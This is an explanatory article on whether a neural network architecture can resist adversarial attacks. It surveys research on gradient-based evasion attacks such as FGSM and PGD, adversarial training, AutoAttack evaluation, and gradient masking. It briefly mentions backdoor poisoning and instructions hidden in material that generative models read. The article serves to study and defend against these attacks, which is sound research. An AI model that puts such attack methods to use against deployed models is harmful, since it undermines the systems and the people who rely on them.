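# Whether any neural network architecture can be robust to every adversarial attack

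## What would it mean for an architecture to be robust to every attack?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, which a training procedure sets using examples. Neural networks recognise images, filter out malware and generate text. Researchers have known since 2013 that an attacker can usually make such a network fail, often with a change to the input too small for anyone to notice. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong, although the correct answer has not changed. A network is robust to the extent that its answers stay correct when someone tries to do this.

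Most defences change how engineers train a network or the data they train it on. Changing the network's architecture might also make it robust. The architecture consists of the network's layers, the connections between them, its size, and its activation functions (the simple nonlinear functions that its units apply). An architecture that was robust by design would be very valuable, since anyone could train it on their own data. No such architecture has won general acceptance. Whether one could exist depends on what "robust" and "every attack" mean, which depends on how the attacks work.

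### How an attacker changes the answer

An image classifier takes a list of numbers as input. Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. The network computes one score per class and outputs the class with the highest score.

An attacker who wants a classifier to mislabel a cat has to make another class's score exceed the cat score. The gradient of a score with respect to the input shows how to do this, because it gives the rate at which the score changes as each input value rises. Training uses the same computation to find gradients with respect to the weights.

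*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains the power of this method using the simplest possible score, a weighted sum of the input values. If an attacker can change each value by at most ε, they can raise the score most by increasing every value with a positive weight by ε and decreasing every value with a negative weight by ε. These changes all push the score in the same direction, so it rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average magnitude of the weights and n is the number of values.

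If the weights for a CIFAR-10 image have an average size of 0.01, and each of the image's 3,072 values moves by 8/255, about 3% of its range, in the direction that raises the score, the score shifts by 8/255 × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 0.96. Moving a single value across its entire range, from 0 to 1, would shift the score by only 0.01. If all the weights have size 0.01 and each value moves up or down by 8/255 at random, with equal probability, the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical shift is about 0.017, some 55 times smaller than the worst case.

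Goodfellow and colleagues argued that popular deep networks, though not weighted sums, are close enough to linear to have the same weakness, and that designers made them so because nearly linear functions are easier to train. In their view, a more nonlinear architecture could better resist attack but would be harder to train. Their fast gradient sign method exploits the networks' near-linearity in one step. It computes the gradient of the network's error, then moves every input value by ε in whichever direction increases the error. With ε at 0.25, it raised a shallow classifier's error rate on handwritten digits to 99.9%.

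The gradient of a real network changes from point to point, so stronger attacks take many small steps. The most common of them, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes a step, moves the image back into the permitted range if necessary, recomputes the gradient and repeats. A lack of usable gradients does not make a model safe. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of the field's first ten years, describes how attackers can fool decision trees, which have no gradient, by using the gradients of a smooth substitute model.

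### The discoveries of 2013

Two groups found the weakness without relying on each other's methods. One worked in computer security, where researchers already knew that linear and similarly simple classifiers could be evaded. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, work that dates from 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) used gradients to get malicious PDF files past detectors that counted keywords in a file's structure. Removing content tends to corrupt a PDF, so their attacker could only add keywords. Against a linear support vector machine, an older kind of classifier with a flat boundary between its two classes, 5 to 10 additions were almost always enough. An attacker who had no access to the detector and trained a stand-in on only 100 files did nearly as well.

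The neural networks in the same experiment at first looked much more robust. Their scores were almost flat over large regions, so the gradient was close to zero and the attack stalled after a few steps. Biggio and colleagues then added a term that pulled the attack towards regions where legitimate files are common, and it evaded the networks much more often. This is an early case of what later papers call gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist but following the model's gradients doesn't lead an attack to them.

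The other group, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, worked on image recognition and coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change that would make a network put an image in a class they chose, while keeping all pixel values valid. They found a barely visible change for every image they tried, on every network they studied. In one set of pictures, the network AlexNet labelled all the altered images as ostriches.

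The same examples often caused errors in other networks, which made the result hard to dismiss as a fault of one design. Szegedy and colleagues computed adversarial digits for a network with two hidden layers of 200 units and fed them to a network with two hidden layers of 100. The smaller network misclassified 20.3% of them, while random noise of greater average size caused it no errors. The larger network misclassified 6.6% of the digits computed for the smaller one. Some examples also caused errors in networks trained on entirely different images.

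### What the attacker wants, knows and may change

Any claim of robustness needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and is allowed to change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) observes that without a threat model, a claim is often either impossible to refute or trivially false.

An attacker may want any wrong answer or a particular one. Someone who writes malware, for instance, only wants it to pass as harmless. Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond its answers to queries, and a grey-box attacker falls in between. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows the whole defence, a principle they take from cryptography, where a system should stay secure even if everything but the key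 is public. They consider tests to be of very limited value unless they use adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence.

For images, limits on what the attacker may change usually take the form of an ℓp norm, a measure of the size of a change. Four are in common use, and they rank the same changes very differently:

| Change to a CIFAR-10 image | ℓ∞: largest change to any one value | ℓ2: Euclidean length | ℓ1: sum of the changes | ℓ0: number of values changed |
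|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96.4 | 3,072 |
| Ten values move by 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 1.0 | 10 |

The perturbation budget, or ε, is the largest change, in a stated norm, that the attacker may make. Common budgets on CIFAR-10 are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. Changing every value in an image by 8/255 stays within the ℓ∞ budget but is more than three times the ℓ2 budget. Changing ten values by 0.1 stays within the ℓ2 budget but exceeds the ℓ∞ budget. Robustness within one budget therefore does not guarantee robustness within the other.

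Real attackers do not have to keep their changes within a norm bound. Carlini and colleagues call norm-bounded threat models highly limited, and note that a malware author can change as much of a program as they like so long as it still does its damage. They defend using norms anyway because the limits are exact, and because a network that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. Withstanding small bounded changes does not show that a network would withstand realistic attackers.

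### Measuring robustness and training for it

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the attacks that the testers tried within a budget. Because a better attack might succeed where those failed, robust accuracy is an upper bound on the share that would withstand every attack within that budget. Random testing can't replace attacks because it is likely to miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion.

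The most durable defence so far has been adversarial training, in which engineers attack the network during training and teach it on the attacked inputs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard form, as a contest between two optimisers:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

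Here θ stands for the weights, x for an image and y for its correct label. S is the set of changes that the threat model allows, and L is the loss, which grows as the network's answer gets worse. The inner maximum represents the attacker's search for the allowed change δ that raises the loss on x the most. The outer minimum represents the trainer's search for weights that keep the loss low even under that change. If the quantity in brackets is close to zero for nearly every image, then no allowed change will make the network misclassify those images, whichever algorithm the attacker uses.

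Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with PGD. For each batch of CIFAR-10 images, they ran seven attack steps against the current network, within an ℓ∞ budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale, and adjusted the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked images. The trained network had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. When the same network was tested against stronger attacks, its robust accuracy fell from 56.1% under the one-step fast gradient sign method to 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

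A published robust accuracy is therefore only as reliable as the attack used to measure it, and researchers had tended to test their own defences with weak attacks. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) removed that choice by introducing AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically and use different loss functions. The third looks for the smallest change to the image that alters the predicted class, and the fourth uses random search without gradients. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

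Using several different attacks matters because a single attack can greatly overstate a network's robustness. On one network in Croce and Hein's study, AutoAttack's four attacks separately left robust accuracies of 40.0%, 32.3%, 79.3% and 20.4%. The 79.3% was the network's clean accuracy, because that attack failed on every image. Together, the four attacks reduced accuracy to 18.5%, compared with the 52.4% reported in the defence's original paper. Of 49 networks with no random component, 48 scored lower under AutoAttack than in their original papers, 13 of them by more than ten percentage points. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network lost only three points, falling from 47.04% to 44.04%. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, and a network that passes it may still be vulnerable to an adaptive attack.

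### Attacks on more than the input

All the attacks so far change the input of a finished model. These are evasion attacks, and they dominate the literature on robust architectures, but an adversary has other ways in. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes, sort attacks by the stage at which they happen, by the attacker's goal, and by what the attacker controls and knows. For systems that classify or predict, the main classes are these:

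- Evasion: the attacker alters inputs to a finished model so that it misclassifies them.
- Poisoning: the attacker alters the data or the process that produces the model. In the backdoor variety, the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later adds the same pattern to an input to trigger a wrong answer.
- Model extraction: the attacker sends queries and works out the model's weights or architecture from the replies.
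- Inference about the training data: the attacker uses the model to find out whether a given record was in the training set (membership inference), or to reconstruct what the records contained.

The taxonomy also covers attacks that make a system slow or unavailable. For generative models, it adds prompt-based attacks, including instructions an attacker hides in material the model will read.

Robustness to one class of attack does not imply robustness to the others. A classifier might give the same answer under every small change of pixels and still have a backdoor that a larger pattern triggers, or reveal which patients' scans it was trained on. Designers do not have the kind of assurance against any of these classes that cryptographers sometimes have. Vassilev and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that no information-theoretic security proofs exist for the widely used machine learning algorithms,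 and that most countermeasures are justified by having appeared to work in practice.

### Every attack, and three claims about an architecture

No classifier could be robust to an attacker without limits. Such an attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, and a network that still answered "cat" would be wrong. An attacker with full access to the machine could also leave the input alone and flip bits in the stored weights. Limits that are too generous also make robustness impossible. Mądry and colleagues pointed out that an attacker who may change each pixel value by more than 0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale can turn any image into the same uniform grey, which leaves nothing to classify. An earlier paper had reported 70% accuracy at a limit of 0.7, but only because the attack it used was weak.

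"Every attack" has meaning only relative to a set of allowed changes. A robust network must withstand every change in that set, including those that no known algorithm would find. Covering every known kind of attack requires several such sets, with limits on things such as the size of a change in each norm, the share of the training data that the attacker may corrupt, and the number of queries. The network must withstand the attacks allowed by each set. It must also be accurate, since a network that answers "cat" to everything never changes its answer under attack but, with ten equally common classes, is right only 10% of the time. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks collapsed into giving the same answer to every input when trained against a strong attacker.

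An attacker faces a trained network, which is the product of its architecture, training data and training method. In one experiment on handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues trained a small convolutional architecture, which applies the same filters at every position in the image, in two ways. After training on ordinary digits, its accuracy was 99.2% on clean images but only 6.4% under the fast gradient sign method with a budget of 0.3. After adversarial training, its accuracy was 95.6% under the same attack and 89.3% under the strongest PGD attack they ran. We therefore can't usefully say whether this architecture is robust without specifying how it was trained.

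Three different claims hide behind the phrase "a robust architecture":

1. Existence: some choice of weights makes the architecture accurate and robust within the allowed changes.
2. Training: a stated training method, on stated data, produces such weights.
3. Guarantee: the architecture is robust whatever its weights.

The existence claim is the easiest to satisfy in principle. Goodfellow and colleagues defended deep networks by citing the universal approximation theorem, which states that a network with even one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired if the layer has enough units. If images of different classes lie further apart than the attacker can reach, some function stays constant around each image, and a large enough network can represent it. The min-max problem expresses the same claim numerically. Mądry and colleagues noted that, for a fixed set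 of allowed changes, its best achievable value depends entirely on the architecture, though it also depends on the data. Training may never find the weights that achieve this value.

Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the universal approximation theorem does not guarantee that a training algorithm will find the robust function, and that ordinary training does not require robustness. Experiments that train a network and then attack it test whether training produces robust weights. A successful attack shows that the trained network is not robust and is evidence against the training method, but the same architecture might still be robust with different weights.

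The guarantee a buyer would probably expect from a robust architecture, that it will be robust for all weights, is unattainable if taken literally. Suppose an accurate classifier's last layer has a separate set of weights for each class. Swapping the "cat" and "dog" sets makes the network label cats as dogs without changing the architecture, so no design of this kind can ensure correct answers for all weights. Stable answers are no easier to ensure. Because images can vary continuously, any network that gives more than one answer has a boundary between answers, and a tiny change to an image right beside that boundary can change its class.

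An architecture can limit how far the scores move, and this limit can hold for every possible setting of the weights. If no allowed change can shift any score by more than 0.5, then an image on which "cat" leads every other class by more than 1.0 is certain to keep its label. A proof of this sort for a particular image is called a certificate. The architecture cannot guarantee the size of the lead, because that depends on the data and the training.

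## Does the choice of architecture change how robust a network is?

Changing only the architecture, while keeping the data and training method fixed, changes robust accuracy, sometimes by more than ten percentage points. But after ordinary training, no architecture in these comparisons came close to withstanding a strong attack at a standard budget. The ranking of architectures also tends to reverse when the attack, the budget or the training method changes. Nearly all of this work concerns evasion attacks on image classifiers.

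### Architectures trained without a defence

The most direct way to isolate the effect of architecture is to train many designs the same way on ordinary images and then attack them all. Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023), in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, did this for all 6,466 distinct designs in NAS-Bench-201, a collection built for research on neural architecture search, in which a program rather than a person chooses the design. Each network repeats a small module, called a cell, with four nodes and six connections. Each connection carries one of five operations: a 1 × 1 convolution, a 3 × 3 convolution, an average over neighbouring values, an unchanged copy, or nothing. There are 5⁶ = 15,625 possible combinations, but only 6,466 distinct designs because many combinations compute the same thing.

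Jung and colleagues attacked every network with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), PGD and two of the four attacks in AutoAttack, mostly at ℓ∞ budgets between 0.1/255 and 8/255. To remove the effect of size, they compared 408 designs that each have two 3 × 3 convolutions and no 1 × 1 convolutions, and therefore the same number of weights. Averaged over all attacks and budgets, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 21% to 40%. In most of the best designs, the convolutions came one after the other.

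A network's wiring therefore matters even at a fixed size. But an average over budgets as small as 0.1/255 is weak evidence of robustness at the standard budget, which is 80 times larger. Even at 1/255, the networks that search algorithms found were fragile. When the best algorithm selected designs by clean accuracy, it found networks that averaged 18.7% accuracy under AutoAttack's adaptive version of PGD. Selecting by accuracy under FGSM instead raised that average to 23.2% and lowered clean accuracy by less than one point.

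At the standard budget of 8/255, the choice of attack can reverse the ranking. Devaguptapu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Robustness*, compared five hand-designed networks with five that search programs had found, all without adversarial training. Four of the ten show the pattern on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Designed by | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under 10-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
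| DenseNet-169 | people | 94.7% | 53.5% | 26.2% |
| ResNet-18 | people | 93.5% | 52.4% | 24.3% |
| NSGA-Net | search | 96.9% | 66.1% | 11.1% |
| DARTS | search | 97.0% | 58.5% | 7.1% |

The searched networks did better against FGSM, a one-step attack, but much worse against PGD. FGSM uses only the gradient at the original image, so a network whose gradient changes quickly near that image can resist FGSM but still be vulnerable to PGD, which recomputes the gradient at each step.

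Devaguptapu and colleagues also built networks from cells chosen at random from the set that DARTS searches. These networks averaged 14.5% accuracy under PGD, about twice the DARTS figure, although results varied widely over the four trials. Searching for clean accuracy may have led DARTS to an unusually fragile design.

Even the 26.2% for DenseNet-169 is probably too high, because ten steps of PGD may not be enough to find every adversarial example. In *NERO-Net*, Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026) trained NSGA-Net ten times without a defence and attacked it with the same budget and step size, but with twenty steps. Its accuracy under attack was 0.00%, against 11.1% in the earlier study. The two teams may have used different versions of NSGA-Net, so the number of steps might not explain the whole difference.

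Valentim and colleagues also tried to evolve a robust architecture. Their program started from NSGA-Net, changed layers and connections at random, trained each candidate on ordinary images, and kept those that scored well on a mix of clean accuracy and accuracy under FGSM. It evaluated 400 candidates in each of five runs. They chose FGSM partly for speed and partly because they expected a stronger attack to reduce nearly every candidate's accuracy to zero, leaving the program no basis for choosing between them.

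After full training, the best evolved network had a clean accuracy of 93.5%. FGSM left 47.9% of its correct classifications unchanged, compared with 39.7% for NSGA-Net, but twenty steps of PGD left only 0.13% unchanged. Valentim and colleagues wrote that it would be misleading to call the network robust.

Selecting for resistance to FGSM did not produce an architecture that benefited more from adversarial training either. After the same adversarial training, the evolved network classified 34.0% of the whole test set correctly under AutoAttack, compared with about 40% for NSGA-Net. The evolved network has eight times as many weights, and Valentim and colleagues suggest that the training settings suited the smaller network better. The evolved network did better against ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5, where 71.0% of the images it had classified correctly stayed correct, compared with 60.8% for NSGA-Net.

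Input size also affects robustness. In *Robust ART*, Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) tested 49 human-designed networks and more than 1,200 searched ones on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Larger networks were more robust in most families, but in the EfficientNet family robustness to ℓ∞ attacks fell as networks grew. EfficientNets take larger images as they grow, and Tang and colleagues suspected this was the cause. Among their searched networks, those with larger inputs were consistently less robust to adversarial attacks.

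Devaguptapu and colleagues used the same image size for all EfficientNets, and their results fit this explanation. Accuracy under PGD rose from 8.1% for the smallest network to 17.0% for one with about four times as many weights, then fell for still larger networks. An answer counted as correct if the true class was among the network's top five. The explanation also agrees with the weighted-sum argument of Goodfellow and colleagues that the attacker's largest possible effect on a score grows with the number of input values.

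### Width, depth and activation functions under adversarial training

Undefended networks fail whatever their design, so it is more useful to compare which architectures gain most from adversarial training. In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) studied this with WideResNet-34-10, a convolutional network used in many papers on defences. It has three stages, each with five blocks of two convolutional layers. The blocks are "residual", meaning each adds its input to the output of its layers.

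Huang and colleagues built 125 networks by giving each of a network's three stages 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks. They trained them all on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD at 8/255 and tested them with twenty-step PGD. Among networks with about 20 million weights, robust accuracy varied by about six points. The standard design, with 46 million weights, scored 51.4% and ranked 45th. The best design, with nine blocks in the first stage, seven in the second and one in the third, scored 54.0% with fewer than half as many weights.

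The five best designs all had a shallow last stage. Making the last stage narrower worked about as well. Cutting its width by 60% raised robust accuracy from 52.0% to 54.3%. Removing the stage completely, however, lowered robust accuracy by about two points. A version of the narrowed design with only 4.3 million weights, less than a tenth of the standard number, scored 54.1%.

Huang and colleagues explain these results as a trade-off. A network needs enough capacity to fit the attacked images, but extra width and depth can make its output more sensitive to changes in its input. The Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input, measures this sensitivity. For a network whose weights are random draws from a normal distribution, and whose activation functions do not magnify changes, they prove that the expected Lipschitz constant L satisfies

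L ≤ product over layers j of (√hⱼ₋₁ + √hⱼ) × σⱼ

where hⱼ is the width of layer j and σⱼ the standard deviation of its weights. If the designer doubles every width and keeps σⱼ the same, each factor grows by √2. Over ten layers, the bound grows 32-fold.

But training changes the weights, so this bound does not predict how sensitive a trained network will be. Huang and colleagues measured sensitivity directly and found that narrowing the middle stage lowered the Lipschitz constant of the whole network but did not make it more robust.

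The advice to shrink the last stage may also depend on adversarial training. Tang and colleagues trained their searched networks on ordinary ImageNet photographs and found that a deeper last stage improved adversarial robustness. The two studies also differ in their data, budgets and base designs, so it is unclear which difference explains the opposite results.

The gains may be smaller than they appear. The best of 125 networks on one test set probably owes part of its lead to luck. Huang and colleagues report the standard WideResNet at 51.4% in one result and 52.0% in another, so two measurements of the same design can differ by about half a point. The gains also shrank under AutoAttack. When the researchers applied their rule to several kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and took each network at its best point in training, robust accuracy rose by 0.2 to 1.6 points.

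Designers can also change a network's activation function while keeping its layers and connections. The most common one, ReLU, outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged, so it has a sharp corner at zero. Others, such as GELU and Swish, have a similar shape but curve smoothly. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, investigated how sharply the function should curve.

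Their argument concerns the curvature of the loss, which describes how quickly the slope of the loss changes as a weight changes. In the simplest case, an input x passes through a weight w to a hidden unit with activation function σ, and then through a second weight v to the output f. If z is the total input to the hidden unit, y is the correct output and the loss is ½(f − y)², then

∂²(loss)/∂w² = (v σ′(z) x)² + (f − y) v σ″(z) x²

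The last term multiplies the second derivative of the activation function, σ″, by the error f − y. Errors stay large for much of adversarial training because the attacker keeps creating them, so σ″ can strongly affect the curvature of the loss. Earlier studies had associated sharply curved losses with worse performance on new images. But an activation function with too little curvature is nearly a straight line, which limits what the network can represent.

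Yu and colleagues tested functions whose maximum second derivative they could set. One was x/(1 + e^(−αx)), which is Swish when α = 1 and has a maximum second derivative of α/2. Robust accuracy peaked when this maximum lay between 4 and 10, across two convolutional networks, two datasets and three forms of adversarial training. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, under AutoAttack at 8/255, the results included these:

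| Activation function | Maximum second derivative | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELU | 1.0 | 78.4% | 43.1% |
| Swish (α = 1) | 0.5 | 82.5% | 48.1% |
| Mish | 0.36 | 82.6% | 48.8% |
| ReLU | infinite | 85.2% | 51.4% |
| GELU | 0.80 | 84.9% | 51.7% |
| Swish form with α = 14 | 7.0 | 87.2% | 54.8% |

Changing one constant in Swish raised robust accuracy by 6.7 points and also improved clean accuracy. But curvature does not explain the whole ranking. ELU curves more sharply than GELU, Swish or Mish, which should put it closest of the four to the best range, but it did worst. ReLU, with its infinitely sharp corner, did almost as well as GELU. Yu and colleagues trained each network only once and measured the curvature of the loss on networks trained without attacks. Their proposed mechanism is plausible, but these experiments do not establish it.

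Search programs can also include adversarial training during the search. Ou, Feng and Sun (2024), in *Towards Accurate and Robust Architectures via Neural Architecture Search*, used gradient descent to choose a design that lowers the loss on both clean and attacked images. They report that the resulting architecture was the most robust in their comparison and, unlike earlier searched designs, transferred well to more complex tasks.

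### Vision transformers and convolutional networks

The longest dispute about architecture concerns vision transformers. A convolutional network builds up its description of an image from small neighbourhoods. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and uses attention, which lets each patch draw on information from every other patch. Several early papers concluded that this made transformers more robust.

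Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) argued in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* that those comparisons were unfair. Some compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network with about 25 million weights, with ViT-B, a transformer with about 86 million. The networks also differed in training data, length of training and data augmentation (random changes to training images that add variety).

Bai and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer with about 22 million weights. After 100 passes through ImageNet without adversarial training, the two models had almost identical clean accuracy, at 76.9% and 76.8%. Under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.001, DeiT-S kept 22.1% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 17.8%. At 4/255, a common ImageNet budget about 16 times larger, both fell to 0%.

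With adversarial training, the transformer DeiT-S at first seemed clearly more robust than ResNet-50, with 35.5% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 compared with 26.4%. Bai and colleagues then gave ResNet-50 parts of the transformer's design and training recipe, one at a time. The transformer's optimiser made training collapse, and its strong data augmentation made training unstable. Replacing ReLU with GELU, which transformers normally use, raised ResNet-50 to 35.5%, level with DeiT-S. The nine-point gap therefore came from the activation function, which is part of the architecture, and not from attention.

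The same experiments show how hard it is to choose a fair training recipe for comparing architectures. When Bai and colleagues trained DeiT-S with the usual ResNet recipe, its accuracy under 100 steps of PGD fell from 40.3% to 31.9%. With the transformer's own augmentation, adversarial training worked only after they introduced the augmentation gradually. Using the same recipe for both can therefore put one architecture at a disadvantage, but if each has its own, it is hard to tell whether a difference in robustness comes from the recipe or the architecture.

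Augmentation also accounted for another apparent advantage of transformers. Under a different attack that covers up to 10% of the image with textured patches, DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 only 19.7%, both without adversarial training. The DeiT-S recipe included CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another. With CutMix and a second form of augmentation, ResNet-50 reached 52.4%.

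In their RobustART benchmark, Tang and colleagues seemed to find something quite different from Bai and colleagues. Under what they called aligned training, transformers were more robust than convolutional networks to adversarial changes and less robust to natural ones such as blur. Bai and colleagues had found that the two were equally robust to adversarial changes after adversarial training, and that transformers were more robust to natural changes. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in the attack budget and the training recipe.

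For adversarial changes, the transformers' advantage in RobustART appeared mainly at very small budgets. ViT-B/16, a transformer without adversarial training, withstood the combined attacks on 22.3% of images at the smallest budgets (0.5/255 for ℓ∞), 0.06% at the middle budgets (2/255 for ℓ∞), and none at the largest. Bai and colleagues also found the undefended transformer ahead at a tiny budget, but both networks had zero robust accuracy at a larger one. The two studies therefore agree about undefended networks, and the parity that Bai and colleagues reported applies to adversarially trained ones.

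For natural changes, the training recipe seems to explain much of the gap. The aligned training in RobustART used only simple augmentation, which suits convolutional networks but leaves transformers undertrained. With it, ViT-B/16 reached only 66.7% clean accuracy, compared with 76.3% for ResNet-50. On ImageNet-C, a test set of photographs degraded by blur, noise, weather and similar effects, ViT-B/16 scored 30.0 and ResNet-50 scored 41.4. Later in the same study, Tang and colleagues trained ViT-B/16 with a recipe designed for transformers, and its ImageNet-C score rose to 41.5. Pre-training on a larger collection of images raised it to 50.2, compared with 42.7 for ResNet-50 after the same pre-training.

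Individual designs still differ in robustness. Tang and colleagues found that two convolutional networks with nearly the same size and clean accuracy kept 36.6% and 23.7% accuracy under PGD attacks with a perturbation size of 0.5/255. Rankings also changed with the test. The transformer DeiT was more robust than the convolutional network ResNeXt at 0.5/255 but less robust at 2/255. Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to local windows, behaved more like a convolutional network than like other transformers.

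RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, shows no clear winner between transformers and convolutional networks. In 2024, the top models for ImageNet under ℓ∞ attacks included both Swin transformers and ConvNeXts, which are convolutional networks with features borrowed from transformers. All of these top models relied on adversarial training.

### How architecture compares with training

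Comparing each change on its own against its baseline gives a rough ranking by size of effect. All the figures below are robust accuracies under AutoAttack, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Change | Data | Before | After | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training of DeiT-S | ImageNet | 0.0% | 35.5% | Bai and colleagues |
| Adversarial training of ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.0% | 26.4% | Bai and colleagues |
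| GELU instead of ReLU in ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 26.4% | 35.5% | Bai and colleagues |
| DenseNet-121 instead of VGG-11 | CIFAR-10 | 39.8% | 50.3% | Huang and colleagues |
| Retuned Swish instead of ReLU in ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 51.4% | 54.8% | Yu and colleagues |
| Narrower last stage and wider early stages in a WideResNet | CIFAR-10 | 49.2% | 50.0% | Huang and colleagues |
| 500,000 extra images and a method that uses them, same WideResNet | CIFAR-10 | 49.2% | 61.0% | Huang and colleagues |

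Adversarial training takes a network from no robustness to some. The baseline for every architectural change in the table is a network that was already adversarially trained. Choosing an older design such as VGG-11 can lower robustness by ten points, but refining a good modern design usually raises it by only a few. In the study by Huang and colleagues, more data and a method that could use it improved robustness over ten times as much as rearranging the network did.

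A designer also cannot simply add these gains together. GELU raised robust accuracy by nine points over ReLU for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, but by only 0.3 points for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The networks, data and training methods all differed, and any of them could have affected the gain.

These comparisons don't rule out the possibility that a better training method might find robust weights. Testing thousands of designs from one collection, such as NAS-Bench-201, also reveals little about designs outside it. The evolved network of Valentim and colleagues was less robust than NSGA-Net in one norm and more robust in another, so even the ranking of those two networks depended on the norm.

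### A weakness that different architectures share

Adversarial examples made for one architecture often fool another, as Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013. Tang and colleagues measured this across their human-designed networks by creating examples with FGSM at 8/255 on one network and testing them on the others. The networks fell broadly into three groups: standard convolutional networks, lightweight convolutional networks for devices such as phones, and networks without convolutions. In most cases, examples made on one network fooled others in its group more often than networks in the other groups.

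Architecture affects which adversarial examples fool a network, but the groups were not completely separate. Examples made on Swin and ViTAE, two transformers that borrow features from convolutional networks, transferred more strongly to all the other families. An attacker who does not know the target's architecture can therefore choose a stand-in model whose examples transfer widely.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed an explanation for why adversarial examples transfer between networks. They suggested that images contain patterns that help predict the correct class, but that people do not notice these patterns and small changes can reverse them. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any pattern that improves its accuracy, so networks with different architectures, trained on similar data, will come to depend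 on many of the same fragile patterns.

Ilyas and colleagues altered ordinary training images slightly so that a trained network assigned each one to another class, then labelled each image with that class. For example, a picture that still looked like a dog to a person was labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled ones, where it did far better than chance. The small alterations must have contained information about the real classes, because what a person could see in the training images didn't match their labels.

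They also found that architectures that learned more from such a dataset were more vulnerable to adversarial examples transferred from the network that had produced the alterations. This supports the idea that shared patterns cause transfer, though it does not show that every adversarial example works this way. It also does not rule out an architecture that ignores the fragile patterns. Such a network would have to give up information that helps it classify ordinary images, and might be less accurate on them as a result.

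Evidence from the board game Go suggests that shared weaknesses extend beyond images with altered pixels. Researchers had trained adversaries that beat superhuman Go programs, often by leading them to misjudge the safety of a ring-shaped group of stones. Those programs used convolutional networks, and one possible explanation was that convolutions handle a large ring badly because they combine information from small neighbourhoods.

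Tseng and colleagues tested whether a different architecture would help in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They built a Go program on a vision transformer, whose attention can connect distant parts of the board directly. Newly trained adversaries still beat it. The transformer was vulnerable to the same general kind of ring-shaped trap as convolutional programs, so convolutions cannot be the whole cause. The adversaries won by playing legal moves, so they needed no perturbation budget.

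## What happened to the designs announced as robust?

Many researchers have designed networks to resist attack, and some reported robust accuracies as high as those from adversarial training. Of the designs that other researchers then seriously attacked, nearly all lost most or all of their claimed robustness. Gradient masking had usually made them look more robust than they were, as it had with the neural networks in Biggio and colleagues' earlier PDF experiment.

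### How adversarial examples stay hidden

Suppose a classifier scores an image 0.30 higher for "cat" than for "dog", and this lead shrinks by 0.10 for every 0.01 that an attacker moves the image in a certain direction. Moving the image by 0.031, just inside the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, turns the lead into −0.01, so the classifier outputs "dog". If the designer adds a last step that rounds the lead to the nearest 0.01, the lead changes only in jumps and is constant between them. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere, so PGD never moves the image. But moving the image by 0.031 still turns the lead into −0.01, and the classifier still outputs "dog".

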